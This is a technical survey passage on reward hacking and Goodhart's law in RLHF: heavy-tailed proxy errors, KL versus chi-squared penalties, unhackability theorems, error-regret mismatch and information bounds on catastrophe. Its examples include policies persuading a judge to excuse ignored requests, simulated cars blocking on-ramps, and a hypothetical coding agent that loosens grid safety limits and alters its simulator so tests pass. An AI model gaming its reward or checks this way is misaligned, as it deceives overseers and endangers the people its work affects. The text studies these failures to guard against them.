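With other variances, utility accounts for a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$ of the score. The proxy rises more than utility, but utility still rises as long as the proxy does.

That changes when large errors are more common than under a Gaussian. The table below gives the expected utility at each proxy reward for three kinds of error, each independent of utility with mean 0 and variance 1. The exponential error has density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|x|}$, and the power-law error has density $\frac{2}{\pi}(1+x^2)^{-2}$.

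| Proxy reward | Gaussian error | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

A high score $t$ is the sum of utility $v$ and error $t-v$. For a fixed score, raising $v$ slightly lowers the log-density of the utility at a rate of $v$ and raises that of the error. The two rates are equal at the most likely split. For Gaussian error the second rate is $t-v$, so $v=t/2$. For exponential tails it is always $\sqrt2$, so $v$ stops rising at $\sqrt2$. For power-law tails it is about $4/t$ when $t$ is large, so $v$ shrinks back towards zero and an extreme score is almost certainly due to error. Such scores are also fairly common, since about one answer in 4,000 scores above 10 with the power-law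 error, compared with about one in a trillion with the Gaussian.

All three proxies have the same correlation with utility over ordinary answers, 0.71, so a developer who checked only the correlation could not tell them apart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same patterns for utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection tightened, expected utility levelled off under exponential errors, while under power-law errors it rose and then fell back to its value before any selection. As a rough limit for the power-law case, they suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

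The limit is much looser if utility has a long tail too. In one example, utility followed a power law with a thinner tail than the error's, and the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million. When utility has the thicker tail, the highest scores belong to the best answers.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the table illustrates the one they call regressional, in which the proxy is an imperfect measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this looks like the easiest variant to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how. With Gaussian error, the correction halves every score and doesn't change the ranking. With power-law error, it would rank an answer that scores 3 above one that scores 10, but making that correction requires knowing the shape of the error distribution's tail.

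In the extremal variant, optimisation produces unusual answers for which the relation between proxy and utility no longer holds. In the causal variant, the proxy tracks something that merely accompanies quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

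In the adversarial variant, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were not capable enough. The policies in the previous section that persuaded a judge to excuse them for ignoring the user's request may be an early case.

### Heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. They call an error heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every $a>0$. The power-law error is heavy-tailed, but the Gaussian and exponential errors are not.

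Their first theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and move a probability of $c/t$ onto the answers that score above $t$. This raises the average by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most about

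$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\hat r>t)},$$

and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression tends to zero.

In the power-law example, putting 1% of the probability on answers that score above 1,000 raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.17 nats. Putting 0.001% on answers that score above a million gives the same increase at only 0.0003 nats. With Gaussian error, a gain of 15 would require at least 56 nats.

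Utility barely changes under these policies. A second theorem shows that if utility is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. For Gaussian utility, the $\sqrt{2K}$ limit from the previous section caps the gain at 0.025 when the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of enormous proxy reward and no gain in utility "catastrophic Goodhart". Neither theorem requires the error to be independent of utility.

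The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find one. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum, because the constant $Z$ in the exponential tilt is infinite for every $\lambda$. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would then increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence without limit, in which case utility could also grow. They are more pessimistic when the KL divergence has a fixed limit, because once the proxy reward is very large, a policy gains more reward by making rare exploits more extreme than by using any of the allowed divergence to improve quality.

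Light tails and independence give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper bound and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\lambda$ tends to zero. The form of the exponential tilt makes this easy to see:

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\;e^{V/\lambda}\,e^{X/\lambda}.$$

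Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the factor $e^{X/\lambda}$ has the same average at every level of utility and cancels out. For a given $\lambda$, utility therefore shifts exactly as if the reward model made no errors, but the errors add KL divergence that doesn't raise utility. In the Gaussian example, expected utility is $1/\lambda$ and the KL divergence is $K = 1/\lambda^2$, half of which comes from raising the error. Utility grows as $\sqrt K$, whereas a perfect proxy would give $\sqrt{2K}$.

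The theorem as stated is slightly too broad, because it requires tails thinner than exponential. Exponential tails count as light under the definition above, but with them the penalised problem has no solution when $\lambda$ is too small (below $1/\sqrt2$ in the table's example).

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimisation method, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. For independent $V$ and $X$, the expected utility of the remaining answers falls back to the average over all answers as the threshold rises, if the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and utility has a sufficiently thinner tail. If the ratio $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ tends to zero and utility has a finite mean but no upper bound, expected utility instead grows without limit. Exponential errors satisfy neither set of conditions, which fits the plateau in the table.

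### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible scores, so their distribution can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But a heavy-tailed distribution could still fit the scores well over a wide range, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

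Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly Gaussian. The Hill estimator provided a further check. It infers the thickness of a tail from the largest observations and should settle on a stable value if the tail is heavy, but it did not settle. Pythia's scores on random strings also looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random strings are less relevant because a policy starts from a language model.

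Sampling reveals little about answers rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only a couple of points above average, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain a large reward with very little KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed utility.

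Later work supports this but doesn't settle it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails themselves. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserves the order of the answers, so the collapse depended on the size of the scores. Best-of-$n$, which uses only the order, would have made the same choices as before.

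Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied the Hill estimator separately to 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use "heavy" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Their results show that score distributions differ a lot between prompts, but they are not evidence of the extreme outliers that Kwa and colleagues were looking for.

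### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet experiments keep finding it. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on utility. They also mention other possibilities, such as OpenAI's reward models having a heavy tail that open reward models lack.

When quality drops below the reference policy's level, there is good reason to believe the first explanation. Best-of-$n$, a threshold and an exponential tilt all give more weight to answers with higher proxy rewards. Among answers with the same error, those with higher utility have higher proxy rewards, so they get at least as much weight. So if errors are independent of utility, none of these methods can lower average utility below the reference policy's, however heavy the tails are.

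Yet training sometimes does much worse than that. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports an RLHF experiment in which a larger reward model stood in for the true utility. That model's score fell from 16.37 for the reference policy to 9.16 after training without any penalty. Reinforcement learning does not reweight answers so neatly, but a fall this large is hard to explain unless the proxy overrates bad answers in particular. Answer C in the first section's worked example, which confidently described a bug that does not exist, was overrated in this way.

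Independence can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the reward model is right on average at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is Gaussian with variance 1, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and the expected utility of answers scoring above a threshold stays bounded however high the threshold is. They state that it tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because among the answers with noisy scores, those with utility near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, but the counterexample still works.

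El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error again averages zero, and it also has the same small variance, at every level of utility. But its tail is slightly thicker for worse answers. As selection becomes stricter, the highest scores come from worse and worse answers, and expected utility falls without limit.

True quality can fall even faster when the error has a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a model in which utility is never negative and large power-law errors occur mostly when utility is close to zero. If the proxy reward must exceed $m$, expected utility falls towards zero in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$ as $m$ grows, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. In this model, a large error is stronger evidence of low utility when the tail is lighter.

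Some kinds of dependence are harmless, or at least simple. If $V$ and $X$ are jointly Gaussian with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, an answer that scores $t$ has an expected utility of

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;t.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the corresponding result for high thresholds when utility varies more than the error ($a>b$), where the slope is always positive. If the error varies more, a strongly negative $c$ can make the slope negative, but then the proxy is misleading from the start. In both cases the relation is a straight line, so utility can't rise and then fall. That requires a proxy that is informative about ordinary answers but misleading about the ones it rates highest.

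### Proxies that are right about ordinary answers

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, but may differ from it arbitrarily elsewhere. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy, which is a stricter test than being past the peak in true reward.

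One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because the two are correlated under normal driving. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

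To limit such behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance from the reference policy with the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so very rare answers raise it far less. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on an answer that the reference policy gives once in a trillion tries. The KL divergence is about 0.22 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100 million.

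Let $\Delta_V$ and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ be the policy's gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_V\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta_{\hat r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

To prove this, we standardise both rewards and write the proxy as $\rho V+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $V$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy raises the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the rest of the proxy's gain must come from $V$. The proof makes no assumption about tails and does not require $V$ and $W$ to be independent.

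Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

$$\Delta_V\;\ge\;\rho\,\Delta_{\hat r}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\hat r}^2}.$$

Their version can guarantee a much larger gain, but both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition, $\Delta_{\hat r}>\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. This condition is hard to meet. If the proxy's scores are Gaussian under the reference policy, the proxy gain from best-of-$n$ grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, while the $\chi^2$ divergence, $n^2/(2n-1)-1$, grows roughly like $n/2$. With a correlation of 0.71, as in the table above, the sharper bound guarantees a gain of 0.39 standard deviations for best-of-3, then declines, and guarantees no gain from best-of-13 onward. Quality may well keep rising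 after that, but the correlation alone isn't enough to rule out a fall below the reference policy's quality.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not guarantee an improvement. Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows because, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out, the true reward there could be anything. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the bound usually applies, but a policy that favours strings the reference policy rarely produces has an enormous $\chi^2$ divergence from it.

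A limit on $\chi^2$ prevents the exploits that a limit on KL allows. If the proxy's variance is finite, Cauchy-Schwarz gives $\Delta_{\hat r}\le\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a small $\chi^2$ divergence rules out a large gain in proxy reward. In the power-law example, putting 1% of the probability on scores above 1,000 gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 470,000. The variant with a threshold of a million has a smaller KL divergence but a $\chi^2$ divergence a thousand times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove similar bounds for Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$.

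They also derive the best policy for a fixed $\chi^2$ budget. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially, so an overrated answer gains far less. These results limit how far the proxy can rise, without showing that utility rises with it. (A later section takes up $\chi^2$-based training with guarantees from finite data.)

In the RLHF experiments, the $\chi^2$ penalty did only slightly better than KL. With the best penalty weight for each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true reward over five training runs of 16.94 with $\chi^2$ and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs (0.27), though the $\chi^2$ runs were more consistent, with a spread of 0.07. Finding the best weight also required the true reward. The $\chi^2$ penalty tended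 to work over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice.

In their other four environments, what the penalty compares matters more than which divergence it uses. The usual RLHF penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's in each situation. That is enough for a single answer to a prompt, but over many steps, small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, policies trained with a penalty on changes in choices did not beat the reference policy with either divergence. Penalising changes in the states and actions the policy reaches reduced the loss by about a third with both.

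## Can any imperfect reward be safe to maximise?

Every guarantee in the previous section depended on a condition, either on the tails of the proxy's errors or on its correlation with utility. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that hardly any imperfect proxy offers the stronger guarantee that any training method could raise it, for any length of time, without ever lowering true quality.

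### Rewards that nobody can hack

Write $J_u(\pi)$ for a policy's average true utility and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)<J_{\hat r}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_u(\pi)>J_u(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if moving from some policy $\pi$ in the set to another, $\pi'$, raises the proxy reward but lowers true utility. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when they differ in true utility.

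Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another that is worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

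Even the first proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true utility of 1. Cleaning the attic half the time, and otherwise nothing, raises the proxy reward to 0.5 but lowers the true utility to 0.5. This illustrates a general theorem that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same average reward) or they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically).

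The proof is short if a policy may flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies. If the rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ has the same proxy reward as the mixture with $p=a$, for some $a$, and the same true utility as the mixture with $p=b$, for some $b$. If $a$ and $b$ differed, the mixture with $p=(a+b)/2$ would score higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. So $a=b$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, by a longer argument, for policies that choose each action from the current state alone.

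For answers to a single prompt, equivalence means that the proxy equals the true utility up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. A proxy that ranks the answers correctly can still be hackable. In the first section's worked example, answers A, B and C had utilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose a proxy scores them 3, 4 and 1, which keeps the order but puts A too close to B. Giving B or C with equal probability has a proxy reward of 2.5 and a utility of 0.5, while always giving A has a proxy reward of 3 and a utility of 0.4. Switching from the mixture to A therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the utility.

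Yet maximising this proxy produces B, the best answer. With the exponential tilt, average utility also never falls as $1/\lambda$ grows. It changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $u$ and $\hat r$ under the current policy, and two scores that rank the answers in the same order never have a negative covariance. Hackability means that a harmful step exists, but training may never take it. So some imperfect rewards are safe to maximise, at least by some methods.

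Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues call it clearly too restrictive. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so a pair of rewards counts as hackable if some excellent policy has a low proxy reward, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Their claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore stronger than what the theorem proves. It is easier to accept their practical advice, which is to use a learned reward to produce a candidate policy in a controlled setting and then validate that policy before deploying it.

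### Fewer policies

Ruling out implausible policies does not help much. The theorem applies to any set that has some volume in the space of policies, such as all policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or all that are nearly deterministic. It also applies to the set of policies within a KL budget, however small, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. So a KL budget can't make a proxy unhackable, though it can limit the damage from a bad one.

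Finite sets of policies are different. For any true reward, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, change the reward gradually until two policies are about to swap places. At the moment when they tie, the proxy has lost a distinction but has not yet misranked anything. (The theorem as stated covers sets of only two policies, but it needs at least three. If the truth prefers one of two policies, a proxy that is neither trivial nor hackable must prefer the same one.)

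Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies considered, as the first section's table shows. The policy trained with $\lambda=0.5$ has both a higher proxy reward and a higher utility than the reference policy, so the badly flawed proxy is unhackable on this pair. It becomes hackable if the $\lambda=0.5$ policy is replaced with the one for $\lambda=0.1$, which has a higher proxy reward than the reference policy but a lower utility.

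*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired with feedback is unhackable on a set of two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. This is a useful guarantee about the end of training, because the final policy can't score higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy while being worse on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover any policy in between.

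### Where the paths part

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are deterministic policies.

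When a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle, and each point in it is a set of probabilities for the three answers. Suppose their true utilities are 0, 1 and 0.6, while their proxy scores are 0, 0.8 and 1. Optimisation starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point on the path | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True utility |
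|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| End | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Inside the triangle, the proxy and the true utility increase in similar directions, because both rise as A becomes less likely. Once A's probability reaches zero, the path can't continue straight, so it follows the edge between B and C towards C, where the proxy is higher. A path that climbed the true utility would reach the same edge but turn towards B.

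In a larger polytope, the path may turn many times, and true reward could start to fall at any turn. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly because the path is further from the proxy's own direction, which also makes true reward more likely to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle $\theta$ between them, after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent. In the example it is 34°.

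If a developer knows an upper bound on $\theta$, the geometry gives a stopping rule. Let $\eta_i$ be the frequencies after step $i$, and $\|\hat r\|$ the proxy's steepest possible slope. Training stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\hat r}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\|\hat r\|\sin\theta.$$

Dividing the left side by $\|\hat r\|$ gives the cosine of the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. If that cosine is below $\sin\theta$, some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall at the next step. In the example, the cosine is 1 inside the triangle and 0.19 along the edge, while $\sin 34°$ is 0.56. The rule therefore stops at the edge, where utility is highest on this path.

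No true reward within the angle can fall before the rule stops training. If the proxy's slope keeps decreasing along the path, the stopping point is also the best one on the path for the worst such reward. However, the rule stops when any such reward could start to fall, and that reward may not be the true one. If the utilities in the example were 0, 0.26 and 0.97, the angle would still be 34°, but stopping at the edge would give a utility of 0.65, whereas continuing to C would give 0.97.

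Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds and other small environments, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It also offers no protection in the worst case if the developer underestimates the angle.

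The angle between a proxy and the true utilities is a poor guide to how training with a KL penalty will affect a language model, because it gives every answer equal weight, however rare the answer is. The flawed proxy in the first section's worked example is at 98° to the true utilities, so steepest ascent would lower utility from the start, but exponential tilting raised it at first.

### Small average error, large regret

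Suppose a proxy, measured on the same scale as utility, is within $\delta$ of utility for every answer. Then a policy change that raises the average proxy reward can't lower average utility by more than $2\delta$, because the proxy can overrate the new policy by at most $\delta$ and underrate the old one by at most $\delta$. Such a proxy is safe to maximise for practical purposes when $\delta$ is small. But training a reward model makes the error small only on average over the data, which is a much weaker property.

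Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call a data distribution safe, for a given error $\varepsilon$ and regret $L$, if optimising any reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that distribution gives a policy with regret below $L$. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error but its optimal policy has high regret.

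One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned from many harmful answers to score them low, but a harmful answer can take countless forms, such as one in an unusual language or one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the emoji version makes up one in a million of the training answers, the reward model can score it above every refusal while adding about one millionth to its average error. A policy that maximises the reward then gives that answer every time.

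A small enough error does rule this out. For a single prompt, let $y^*$ be the best answer, $\hat y$ the one with the highest proxy reward, and $e(y)$ the size of the proxy's error on answer $y$. Then

$$u(y^*)-u(\hat y)\;\le\;e(y^*)+e(\hat y)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{D_{\min}},$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer in the data distribution. The second step holds because each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least $D_{\min}$. Fluri and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on the rarest case for tasks with many steps. So if the data distribution gives every case some probability, there is always an error small enough to make it safe.

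For a language model, that error would have to be below $e^{-1340}$ to cover a token sequence as rare as the high-reward one that Kwa and colleagues found.

With a fixed average error instead, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution can be unsafe because it rarely contains the behaviour of just one bad policy. Sometimes no distribution is safe. If harmful answers come in more than 100 separate styles, at least one style must make up less than 1% of the data, however the developer collects it. A reward model could then be completely wrong about that style and still have an average error of no more than 1%.

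Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the reward still suffices for safety when training includes a KL penalty. Even a perfect reward wouldn't lead to the best policy under this penalty, so the natural target is to do better than the reference policy. They also prove, however, that standard RLHF is unsafe whenever each prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give. The training comparisons come from the reference policy, so they hardly ever include that answer.

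The exponential tilt determines how large the reward model's mistake must be for the trained policy to favour a bad answer. Suppose ordinary answers all score 0, $\lambda=1$, and the reference policy gives the bad answer one time in a billion. The reward model must score that answer at about 25 for the trained policy to give it 99% of the time. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the required score would rise only to about 32, but the answer would be about a thousand times less likely to appear in the data.

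The penalty protects much better if the scores can't be so extreme. When no two scores differ by more than $\Delta$, the tilt multiplies the probability of any answer, or any group of answers, by at most $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With $\Delta=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the factor is about 22,000, so an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy still has a probability below 1 in 45,000 after training. The same bound limits how much training can promote a rare good answer.

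All of this concerns the worst reward model that fits the error bound, and Fluri and colleagues are candid that their definition ignores how likely training is to produce it. Deep learning usually does better than its worst case. They offer error-regret mismatch as a possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. That seems right. The theorems show that a low average error can't be the whole of a safety argument, and leave open how often it misleads. (The next section turns to guarantees that assume the data cover the right answers.)

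### How much must a safe proxy know?

Regret can also overstate danger, because a policy can fall far short of the best one and still be much better than having no AI system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead when maximising a proxy does serious harm. In their model, a highly capable agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy whose outcome has the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on the outcome.

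Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by two reference values. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or human preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does neither good nor harm. The "primordial value" $\bar V$ is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward chosen without such information. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the arbitrary goal.

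They illustrate this with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This makes a major blackout much more likely. An incompetent agent could hardly cause this, because nobody would accept its code.

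The main theorem says how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward to keep such an agent above the threshold. For each outcome, take the probability that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and let $p$ be the largest of these values. Under conditions discussed below, avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(u;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big).$$

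The left side is the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward $u$ and the proxy. The right side is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with the given probabilities.

A simple case shows where the factor $1/p$ comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the outcomes are divided at random into $1/p$ groups. Only one group is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so in every group the outcome with the highest proxy reward must usually be safe. Ensuring this for one group takes at least as many bits as the KL term. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the bits needed for the $1/p$ groups add up.

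With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$, the KL term is only 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. For comparison, a ranking of nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, so the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT conveyed at most about 610,000. But a reward model starts from a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing, which adds an unknown number of bits about what people want.

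Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Specifying a single outcome in full might take terabytes, and a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far fewer if many outcomes are safe.

### Conditions on the information bound

This bound applies to every proxy that carries too little information, whereas the results on unhackability and error-regret mismatch rely on a single unlucky policy or reward model. However, the bound requires strong assumptions about the world.

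One assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that judging one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful because this is false. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, every outcome in a group has the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. Here $p$ is the chance of attaining any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. But if a group contains ten billion outcomes, each attainable independently with a chance of one in a billion, the agent can nearly always reach one of them, and the factor $1/p$ drops from a billion to about 1.

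The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives reasons to doubt this. People have long shaped the world to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted human preferences to the world, for example to the oxygen in the air. The state of the world is therefore evidence of what people want, and it also affects which outcomes an agent can attain.

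That paper replaces their definition of catastrophe too. They now consider the primordial value problematic, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do, which isn't obvious. The new definition compares the agent's performance with a "baseline value" $V^{\varnothing}$, the result if nobody deploys the agent, and an "orthogonal value" $V^{\perp}$, the value of a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

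$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

The number $\eta$ measures how much of the benefit of human activity the agent has undone. In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has undone half. In the computer game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player keeps building, while a very simple sequence of states might be empty air or a random jumble of blocks. The paper argues for the definition with examples like these and does not extend the information bound to it.

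How far the bound applies to RLHF depends on what is being rewarded. Marklund and colleagues distinguish rewards for outcomes from rewards for actions, such as imitating a person, and they count RLHF as a way of specifying rewards for outcomes. But a chatbot's reward model usually scores the text of an answer, and the chatbot can produce any text. If the answer to a single prompt is the outcome, $p=1$ and the bound shrinks to the KL term. With many equally likely prompts, $1/p$ is the number of prompts, but the bound's large value then depends on the unrealistic assumption that judgements about one prompt give no information about another. The bound is more worrying for agents whose rewards depend on what happens after they act.

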